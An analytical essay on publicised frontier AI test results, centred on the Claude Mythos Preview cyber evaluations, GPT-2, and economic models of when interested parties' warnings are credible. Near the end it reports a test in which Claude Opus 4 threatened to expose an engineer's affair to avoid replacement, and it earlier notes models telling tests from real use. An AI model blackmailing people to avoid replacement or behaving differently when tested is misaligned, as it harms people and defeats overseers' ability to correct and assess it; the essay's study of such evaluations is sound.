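# Alarming test results from frontier AI models: the incentives to publicise them and the ways to verify them

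## What a publicised capability evaluation is

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when testers try to get the best performance out of it. Companies and government institutes run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many of the tests concern abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or deceiving the people who supervise the model. Testers often publish their results, some of which are alarming. On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that it would not offer the model to the general public. Some newspapers treated this as a looming disaster, while some critics treated it as marketing. To judge between these views, readers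 need to know what such a test measures and how its results come to be reported in the news.

### Who tests, and what a test consists of

Developers test their own models first. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, uses the company's models to attack software. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the research organisations METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, as did government bodies. Some governments have a permanent testing institute that publishes its own findings, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Developers put most of their results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model (the one for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages), and the striking ones in blog posts,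 which are the press's main source.

One of Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser shows the parts of a capability evaluation. The testers gave the model 50 categories of crash that an earlier model had found in Firefox 147. They placed it in an isolated container with Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked for an exploit, a program that turns a flaw into control of the machine. They ran five trials per category, 250 in all, and scored each trial 0 for no progress, 0.5 for a controlled crash and 1 for full control. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Elicitation is everything testers do to get a good performance from the model, including the prompts, tools, time and computing budget they give it. Testers sometimes also remove the model's safeguards. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic ran several versions of Mythos Preview, including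 one without safeguards, and reported the highest score among them. That score estimates the upper limit of what the model can do, and an ordinary customer would get weaker results.

A score and a capability are different things. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define a capability as a latent property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. The standard model in psychometrics, the science of mental testing, gives the probability of success on a task as

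P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success rises as capability passes difficulty. With a = 1, a system succeeds about 88% of the time on tasks two units below its capability and about 12% of the time on tasks two units above it. The same system can therefore score 88% or 12%, and a percentage means little until one knows how hard the tasks were.

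Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted. It needs its own tests, because a model that can break into a bank's network may never try unless someone asks it to. Almost all the cyber results for Mythos Preview are about capability, because a person told the model to attack.

Developers set thresholds for some dangerous capabilities and say they will add safeguards to a model, or hold it back, if it reaches one. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated documents setting out such commitments in 2025. The wording of the thresholds leaves room for judgement. Anthropic, for example, set one at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use weapons capable of catastrophe, and found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed it.

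Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm in the world. It depends on the model's capability, but also on who can use it, what they could already do without it, and what defences they would meet.

### Five steps from test to headline

The set-up produces a score. People interpret the score as an ability, and the ability as a real-world danger. Someone then cites the danger to justify a decision, and the press reduces all of this to a few words. Errors can enter at every step, and not all of them exaggerate the danger.

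*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the Firefox test, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. The score was accurate and the improvement was large, but the test measured something narrower than "hacking Firefox" because the harness left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost every success also used the same two bugs, so the 181 exploits look more like a few feats repeated than 181 separate ones. Mythos Preview still outperformed older models when Anthropic removed those two bugs, and across both versions of the test it exploited four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. Grading mistakes can also make a score wrong. On Cybench, a set of hacking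 puzzles, Anthropic found that its own grading had marked correct answers as wrong.

A test score can overstate or understate a model's ability. A high score may reflect memory, as Carlini and colleagues noticed when the model, tested on some known Linux flaws, referred to attack walkthroughs that other people had already published. This is one reason they moved to zero-days, previously unreported flaws that a model cannot have memorised. Weak elicitation, on the other hand, may produce a low score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites work by METR in which better elicitation changed results on some tasks more than a newer model did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound, and holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability.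 Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. A success that memory cannot explain is therefore stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure is.

Inferring danger from ability is harder. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a completed task reveals little about when a system would attempt it, how reliably it would succeed, or whether its deployment would allow the feared consequences. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and an attacker could have triggered a number of them remotely. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of these remotely because Linux has several layers of defence, though it did succeed with attacks that start from an ordinary user account on the machine. Anyone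 who saw only the number of flaws would have missed this. A test can also understate the danger, since it may leave out tools and accomplices that a real attacker would have. The AI Security Institute itself calls evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world impact.

A developer can respond to a real danger in more than one way. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview with filters that block hacking requests, which is roughly what it planned for later models. It said it held the model back mainly because of its cyber abilities, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later specified that the most worrying of these was its skill at combining flaws into complete attacks. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the system card. The system card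 also concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low", but this does not quite contradict Anthropic's stated reason, because the conclusion covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, not cyberattacks. Since the restriction was voluntary, Anthropic could have had other reasons for it as well, and critics question its motives.

The press then shortens the results, which can make them sound more alarming or more reassuring. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* quotes the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote that wide availability of the model would let every criminal and terrorist group hack any major infrastructure system. Anthropic had made strong claims, but not that one. The AI Security Institute, whose simulated network had no active defenders, wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack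 well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model can't reliably do so. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* made the result sound more alarming by attributing the word "unprecedented" to the institute, whose post does not contain it.

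### The Mythos Preview announcement

Anthropic made its claims about software flaws in three documents on 7 April: the system card, the technical report by Carlini and colleagues, and a launch page. (A separate risk assessment covered the chance that the model itself would misbehave.) The launch page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), makes the broadest claims. It states that in a few weeks the model had identified thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. It also states that AI models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws.

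Under the restricted release, called Project Glasswing, eleven partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned. By June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) cited more than 10,000 serious flaws found by partners.

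The technical report explains how the search worked. Researchers put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and, in a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then worked on different files, reading code, running the program and testing their guesses. A final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. Human contractors checked the most severe reports before Anthropic passed them to the software's maintainers.

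Outsiders could check a few of the results immediately. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model found it in about a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, let anyone on the internet take full control of certain servers, and the model both found the bug and wrote a working exploit. These two results are strong evidence because a specialist can check them against public code without trusting Anthropic. A third well-known example, featured on the launch page, is weaker. It is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. Carlini and colleagues judge that it is not critical and would be hard to exploit.

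Most of the announcement could not be checked that day, because over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet and describing them would have helped attackers. The figure of "thousands" was an extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if that rate held, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. The launch page left out this condition, which matters because Anthropic sent the contractors its most severe findings, and the 198 may not resemble the rest. The model also reported many errors in program logic, such as a way around a login page, which are harder to confirm automatically than bugs that corrupt memory.

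For some unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a document but nobody can feasibly turn back into it. When the company later releases the document, readers can confirm that it existed on 7 April. Until then a hash proves very little, and Anthropic concedes in a footnote to the technical report that the file behind it could be empty. The appendix lists 15 hashes, compared with thousands of claimed flaws. The most frightening results, including attacks on complete browsers with their defences switched on, were public only as hashes. One of these attacks would have given an attacker control of the operating system's core if a victim simply visited a web page, though Anthropic's researchers had worked with the model to make the attack more severe.

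Nobody could rerun the tests without access to the model, and the comparison with human experts had no human control group. The technical report's support for that comparison is testimony from professional penetration testers, who told the researchers that some of the exploits would have taken them weeks. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

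### The precedent of GPT-2

Critics of the announcement often cite GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI introduced in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which OpenAI published with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, among its authors, warned of misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI released a small version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the site fast.ai, set out a case for release. Larger versions followed in stages. By the summer OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and some researchers told MIT Technology Review that withholding it had become moot. Nine months after the first announcement, OpenAI released the full model and code, having seen "no strong evidence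 of misuse", though it admitted that it could not know of every threat and that a partner had shown how to tune the model to write extremist propaganda. Parmy Olson's column in The Straits Times, *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, says that OpenAI called the model too dangerous to release and that "nothing happened" afterwards. The 2019 post does not call the model "too dangerous to release", and describes the decision as an experiment that might prove wrong. The lack of evident harm after the release suggests that the fears were too high for GPT-2, but it is a weak guide to Mythos Preview. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, its evidence consisted of language benchmarks and hand-picked samples of text. Tests on readers came later that year. In Cornell University research that OpenAI cited in the summer, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real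 New York Times articles. Anthropic could point to working attacks on real software from the first day.

Both announcements raise three questions. Who gains and who loses from the publicity? How much of a reported result can someone check without the model or the test environment? What would a result have to show to justify a claim about risk in the world?

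## What economic theory says about warnings from an interested party

Outsiders could check a few of Anthropic's claims immediately but had to take most of them on trust. Economists model checkable and uncheckable claims separately. In both models, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and cares how the receiver responds. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places the two models at opposite ends of a continuum. At one end the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, and at the other he can lie without direct penalty. Most test announcements fall somewhere between, because a company that invented a result would risk its reputation.

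### Warnings that nobody can check

Cheap talk is a message that takes no money or effort to send and that the receiver cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when the two sides' interests differ, the sender can credibly reveal only a range in which the truth lies. Messages carry more information when the interests are closer.

A small example shows why. Suppose a model's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the public wants an accurate estimate. The company knows the number and wants the public's estimate to be higher than the truth by an amount b. Exact figures cannot stay credible, because the company would inflate any figure that the public believed. A coarse message can survive. Let the company call danger "low" below some boundary x and "high" above it. The public then estimates the middle of each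 range, x/2 or (1 + x)/2. At the boundary the company must be indifferent between the two words, so its preferred estimate, x + b, has to lie halfway between them:

x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. The company calls 70% of models highly dangerous, and the public correctly takes the phrase to mean about 0.65. Once b reaches 0.25, the boundary disappears and the company's words carry no information, which economists call babbling. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible at one extreme, when the two sides' interests coincide, and only babbling is possible at the other, when one side's gain is the other's loss.

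People outside a company cannot observe b, but they can observe whether its warnings vary from one model to the next. If the company attaches the same warning to every new model, the warning does not help anyone tell the models apart.

The basic model covers a single conversation. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models repeated interactions in which AI agents report their confidence to users, and finds that reputation does not keep the agents fully honest. An agent can safely exaggerate to a user who trusts it completely, because she reads a failure as an honest mistake. A user also learns how good the agent is only if she gives it the task. An AI company that warns about a model and then withholds it is in a similar position, because events cannot prove the warning wrong while few people have the model.

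### Results that the audience can check

The opposite model assumes a salesman who can hide data but cannot falsify it. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that a sensible buyer will treat anything withheld as unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year in a paper on warranties.

Smith explains the logic in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* using students' grades, spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that the silent ones average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing their grade. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, so more of them reveal theirs, and the process continues until employers assume that any silent student has the lowest grade.

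This result depends on the strong assumption that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", as Milgrom points out. People outside an AI company usually cannot do this, because they do not have a list of the tests it ran. The sender must also lose nothing by disclosing. In Smith's lecture, such a loss keeps some middling senders quiet; if students lost the equivalent of 0.2 grade points by revealing a grade, those below 2.4 would say nothing. AI companies do stand to lose by disclosing details of unpatched flaws, so their silence about those details is poor evidence that the details are weak.

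Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One of his answers, as Smith presents it, is that the market does not know whether the manager has any information. Suppose half the students have no grades yet and cannot prove it. A student with a poor grade can now hide among them. Students stay silent if their grade is below the average for everyone who is silent, about 2.83 in this case. Employers still mark silent students down, but much less than before. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* applies the idea to product tests that are occasionally inconclusive, where a seller with a bad result can keep quiet and let buyers suppose that the test was inconclusive. Dangerous-capability tests are often inconclusive too, as Anthropic's were on biological weapons.

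It is also unclear which results count as bad for an AI company. A company that mainly wants to impress investors would hide unimpressive results, while one that is mainly worried about regulators would hide alarming ones. If a system card omits a test that earlier cards included, the company may have skipped it, found nothing, or found something it would rather not discuss. Outsiders can easily see the omission, but they would need an audit or a compulsory list of tests to interpret it.

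Smith notes that managers issue bad news more often than the disclosure models can explain, and suggests that they may fear lawsuits, want to seem forthcoming, or be considering the effects on customers and rivals. It is fairly ordinary for a company to publish something unwelcome about itself, so one need not assume a marketing plan behind it.

### Warnings that cost something

A sender can also make a claim credible by paying for it. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, treated education as a way for talented workers to show employers their talent. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* writes the cost of e years of education as c₁e for one group of workers and c₂e for the other, with c₂ smaller than c₁. If passing for a member of the abler group is worth G, then education separates the groups when

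c₂e < G < c₁e.

The abler workers find the education worth its price and the others do not. This can hold even if the education teaches nothing useful.

For an AI company, the comparable act is to announce a danger and give up sales by holding the model back. This signals real danger only if the sacrifice is worth making for a dangerous model and not for a harmless one. That may be so, because releasing a dangerous model could bring lawsuits, which makes withholding it less costly than withholding a harmless one. But if the company lacks the computing power to serve many customers anyway, it gives up few sales by withholding either kind of model, and outsiders learn little from the decision. Even a large sacrifice is weak evidence if the company would have made it with a harmless model too. Outsiders can see some of the relevant facts, such as prices, capacity and what comparable models earn,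 but they can't see what the company would have done with the other kind of model.

With some signals, the sender is penalised only if it later breaks its word. Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this kind of signal, called "tying hands", in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could reassure rivals about powerful AI. A company's public promise to hold back any model above a capability threshold works the same way. Two weaknesses that Patell and Guest identify apply to this promise too: the gain from breaking it may grow until it exceeds the penalty, and the people in charge, or their aims, may change.

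### One result, two audiences

A failed brake test is bad news for both drivers and the carmaker's shareholders. A cyber test of an AI model is unusual because the same score measures both danger and capability. The Firefox exploits were worrying to anyone who defends a network, but they also suggested to investors that the model was very good with code.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, provide a model for this. A sender knows which of two states is true and talks to two receivers. Let v₁ be what he gains from one receiver when she believes the truth rather than the falsehood in state 1, and v₂ the same in state 2. Let w₁ and w₂ be his gains from the other receiver. An honest public message is possible only if

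v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

If investors reward power, an AI company wants them to believe its model is dangerous, whether or not it is. If regulators and the public respond to danger with restrictions, the company wants them to believe the model is harmless, even if it is dangerous. Neither audience could trust what the company told it in private. When the company speaks to both in public, its incentives to exaggerate the danger and to play it down may cancel out, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants bond raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

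Whether the temptations do cancel depends on the stakes. The numbers below are illustrative and the units arbitrary.

| Gain from investors if the danger is real | Gain from investors if it is a false alarm | Cost imposed by regulators and public | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | Announces danger only when it is real |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | Always announces danger |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Never announces danger |

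The warning is credible in the top row because a false alarm earns little from investors, as would happen if customers soon tried the model and found it ordinary. In the middle row, investors pay almost as much for a false alarm as for a true one, perhaps because they pay before anyone can check, so the warning is uninformative. If investors paid exactly the same in both cases, and the costs imposed by regulators were also the same, the company would be honest only if the gain from warning exactly equalled the cost. For a warning to be credible, then, the company must do worse from a false alarm than from a true one, and the presence of a worried public is not enough.

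A second audience can also destroy credibility, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A company might be candid with a security agency in private because it wants help with defence, but exaggerate in public because investors are listening. Farrell and Gibbons give the similar example of a letter of recommendation, which may be less honest if its subject will read it. If subversion is occurring, private briefings should be more measured than blog posts about the same test, and anyone who obtained both could compare them.

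The model simplifies by assuming only two states and a sender who knows which is true. A babbling outcome is also always possible, so the two conditions allow honesty but do not guarantee it. The model's main predictions have still held up fairly well in the laboratory. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) had 48 Princeton students play the game for money, first with one receiver and then with two. Senders changed their behaviour as predicted in all ten comparisons, and receivers did so in eight. Receivers tended to concentrate on their own relationship with the sender and partly ignore the other receiver, though less so with practice. Newspaper readers may likewise overlook that investors are reading the announcement too.

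*Silence is Safest* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Philip Bond and Yao Zeng, describes a different model, in which a firm dislikes risk and does not know whether its audience will be, say, an investor or a regulator. Extreme information is the riskiest to reveal because the possible audiences would react so differently to it, so firms disclose middling results and withhold extreme ones. Bond and Zeng cite a finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings. Anthropic's decision to publish very striking cyber results does not fit this pattern, although outsiders would not know about extreme results that a company had withheld.

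### How much a motive should count

Bayes' rule quantifies these considerations. Milgrom uses its odds form, in which the odds after hearing some news equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here, that ratio is the probability that the company would announce danger if the danger were real, divided by the probability that it would do so if the danger were not real.

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any company. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. The company would announce danger 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe, because the company likes the publicity. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an announcement raises the odds to 1.5 to 4 and the probability to 27%. If a more scrupulous company would announce danger only 10% of the time when the model was safe,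 the ratio would be 9 and the probability would rise to 69%.

The announcement raises the probability of danger in both cases, but by very different amounts depending on the company's motive. If the company would announce danger 90% of the time whether or not there was any, the ratio would be 1 and the reader should stay at 20%. The announcement should lower the probability only if the company were more likely to announce danger when there was none, which would be strange. If the publicity-seeking company announced nothing, the reader should drop to about 6%, because the company would probably have announced any danger it found.

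This reasoning treats the announcement as a claim without evidence that readers can check. When the company does provide such evidence, as with the FreeBSD exploit, its habits matter much less.

### How many tests lie behind the headline

A company can mislead without saying anything false by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a model is harmless and the company runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The probability that none of them gives a false alarm is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance of at least one alarming result that the company could publicise.

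The strength of the evidence from an alarm therefore depends on how many tests the company ran. With the same 20% prior, and assuming generously that a dangerous model always sets off at least one alarm, an alarm from the company's only test raises the probability of danger to 83%. At least one alarm from 20 tests raises it to 28%. Four or more alarms out of 20 would be much stronger evidence, since chance alone produces that many less than 2% of the time. But real tests are rarely independent, because they share a model, a harness and often a grader. Shared errors make false alarms occur together, so several alarms may be weaker evidence than they appear.

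Milgrom analyses a salesman who can report only his k best results out of N. The buyer can allow for this by assuming that the unreported results are no better than the worst reported one. This works only if the buyer knows N. Milgrom mentions but does not explore the case in which N is hidden, which is the usual case with AI tests.

The company also chooses the tests. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) examine how far a sender can influence a rational receiver by choosing what information to produce. Suppose the public will act once it thinks a model is at least 50% likely to be dangerous. A company that wants action could pick a test that flags every dangerous model and a quarter of the harmless ones. If 20% of models are dangerous, a flagged model is exactly 50% likely to be dangerous. The test flags 40% of models when only 20% are dangerous, and the company never has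 to misreport a result. A company that wanted to reassure people could choose lenient tests in the same way, so it is worth asking what other tests the company ran, whether its announcement is alarming or reassuring.

Selective reporting can undermine claims that a model succeeds often, cheaply or on typical targets, because those claims depend on the number of failed attempts. It does not undermine the claim that a particular flaw exists, since the OpenBSD flaw would be just as real if the model had needed a million runs to find it.

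### Two arguments from motive

A common argument is that alarming results are false because the company reporting them profits from fear. This argument depends on several premises. The first is that publicity about danger brings the company money or influence, which is plausible and partly observable in sales, investment and policy. The second is that these gains outweigh the harm to the company from regulation and lost trust, which is harder to establish. The third is that the company would have announced the danger even if its tests had found none. Profit alone does not establish this, because a company may profit from a true warning too, and in the top row of the table it profits only from a true one. For checkable results, the argument also assumes that the company could fake or distort them without anyone noticing.

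Even if all of those premises are granted, they would show only that the company's word carries no information, not that its claim is false. A reader who gave the claim a 20% chance of being true before the company spoke should still give it 20%. Showing that the claim is false takes separate evidence, such as a failed replication or a fault in the test. The argument can legitimately lower the likelihood ratio, for example when a critic shows that the company has often raised false alarms.

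Defenders of the companies sometimes argue the reverse, that a warning's cost to the company shows it is true. This follows only if the warning costs more than it brings in, which a visible sacrifice does not show, and if the company would not have accepted that loss without a real danger. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a sender who makes the argument properly, by telling the receiver that he has a strict incentive to persuade her if his claim is true and no such incentive if it is false. Companies that point to their lost revenue usually make only half of this argument, since they describe what the warning costs and leave out what a false one would have earned.

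Another limitation of the economic models is their assumption that an informed sender knows the truth. A costly warning may show that a company sincerely believes its AI model is dangerous, but a sincere company can still misread a test. Suppose an honest company runs one test and announces whatever it finds. If the test catches every dangerous model but also flags 10% of harmless ones, a warning raises the reader's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 71%. The remaining doubt comes from the test's false positives, not the company's motives.

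## What AI companies gain and lose by publishing alarming results

The economic models do not settle what AI companies gain and lose by publishing frightening results. In September 2026 the Associated Press asked analysts, former officials and the companies about this, and the Los Angeles Times ran the article as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had recently called for independent tests of advanced models before release, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent US regulators a draft of the necessary filing, so it was already preparing for the sale when it issued all its warnings that summer.

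### Investors

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told the AP that the calls for caution seem meant to win favour with investors before the share sales and the US midterm elections. Executives had money at stake. A day after Anthropic's shares began trading in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, each sold more than $280 million of shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

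Some investors don't find danger attractive. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* that "model misbehavior" gives small investors reason to doubt whether AI companies can keep growing. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose.

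Share prices offer a partial test of whether markets reward such announcements. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return that its usual relationship to the market would predict. The abnormal return of firm i on day t is

ARᵢₜ = Rᵢₜ − (αᵢ + βᵢRₘₜ)

where Rᵢₜ is the share's return, Rₘₜ is the return on a benchmark, and α and β come from earlier trading. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, applied this method to 31 firms after Anthropic promoted Claude's ability to modernise old business software. Over three days around 24 February 2026, eight firms that earn money from such software, including IBM, did about 6.4% worse than predicted. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment firms that may still run on it did 2.6% worse. When Gong left out the first of the three days, however, the eight firms' loss shrank to 0.9%, so nearly all of it came the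 day before the chosen date, when CNBC covered the story. Gong calls the exercise exploratory. It measures other firms' losses, not Anthropic's gain, and the announcement was a sales pitch and not a warning.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of frontier models by five developers. In the three days around a release, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by about 1.1%, compared with about 0.3% for releases by other developers. Investors apparently welcome new frontier models, but a release brings new abilities, prices and safety findings at once, and the results don't show which of these investors liked.

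News about Mythos Preview moved the same shares in both directions. The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 7% and 6% in one day in late March, after Fortune first reported on the model. They rose 6.2% and nearly 5% in April when Anthropic named them as partners in Project Glasswing, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. Security and software shares fell again later that week, and CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* attributed this to renewed worry about the model's ability to find flaws. Investors seem to have been guessing who would profit from the model, so the price moves tell us little about how dangerous it was.

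Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November. The company sold them at $83, and they opened at $111.50 but ended the first day at $97.17, as the Nasdaq index fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They first closed below $83 on 24 November, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). Axios reported the same day that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered unreleased models too dangerous to release. The timing doesn't show that the report caused the drop, because the shares had already been falling for days, and The Straits Times pointed to a sell-off in technology shares, high valuations, sales by insiders and cheaper competitors.

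The shares then gained about 16% on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The news that day included Amodei's statement that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment (making a model do what people intend). An automated market note, MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*, rated the delay as neutral and listed revenue growth and expected purchases by index funds as positive. By 4 December the shares were at $126, 52% above the offer price, after news of Anthropic's work on weaknesses in encryption. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported that US agencies had said recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares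 Climb 4.1%* rated the encryption work as good for the shares because it might attract business and government customers.

An alarming result can therefore look like good news to investors, but this evidence covers one company over about two weeks, when several other things were happening. None of these studies tests the investor motive properly, which would require comparing announcements that reveal similar ability but differ in how alarming they are.

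### Smaller rivals and regulation

Rolfes also argued that the large companies are building a "moat", with safety as the excuse. If investors, chipmakers and cloud providers come to see a few companies as the safest bet, smaller competitors will find it harder to get money and computing power. Anthropic has a plausible interest in this, since it has warned that cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could push its prices down. But its size already protects it from small rivals, regardless of any safety claims. It plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, which a start-up could not match.

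Critics also accuse the companies of spreading fear to get rules that suit them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, told the AP that the companies are not asking for more oversight from that centre, and instead promise to set their own audit terms and choose their own evaluators. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation lab, so he also has an interest in who does the checking. Anthropic has proposed a safety bill, which would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*.

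Anthropic told the AP that it has called for regulation for several years. AI companies openly campaign to influence the rules, but it is less clear that this is why they publish alarming test results. The federal government was unlikely to be persuaded by such warnings in 2026, when Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico. A company that issued warnings only to obtain favourable rules would be taking those risks with no assurance of success, though it might hope for a friendlier Congress after the midterms.

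### Attention to present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of existential risk draws attention away from dangers that already exist, such as military AI systems that kill people. The AP says the companies would also rather avoid discussing data centres, surveillance and uncontrolled hacking. Less attention to these subjects would benefit the companies whether or not they intended it. But the AP's article has no evidence that coverage or regulation of present harms declines after a warning, which would be needed to show that warnings have this effect. Shoker's argument also applies better to speeches about extinction than to results on hacking, which is itself a present harm.

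Sacks distrusts the companies' warnings and thinks they exaggerate the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, also distrusts them, but he believes that the danger is real and that the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to do something about it.

### Customers and staff

Amodei himself has described one commercial motive. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his claim that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can understand and control.

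If customers want models they can control, results about a model's capabilities should affect them differently from results about its propensities. Hacking is a useful skill, but a tendency to blackmail users is a fault. In May 2025 Anthropic published a test in which Claude Opus 4, placed in a fictional company, frequently threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reported that some people said such results made them distrust both the model and the company. Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead at Anthropic, had told Goldman that the company shares its safety standards to put pressure on other developers. A company that cared only about customers would probably have published the hacking results and withheld the blackmail results. Anthropic published both, which counts against the simplest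 version of the theory that alarming results are marketing, unless the company expected buyers to see blackmail as a sign of intelligence.

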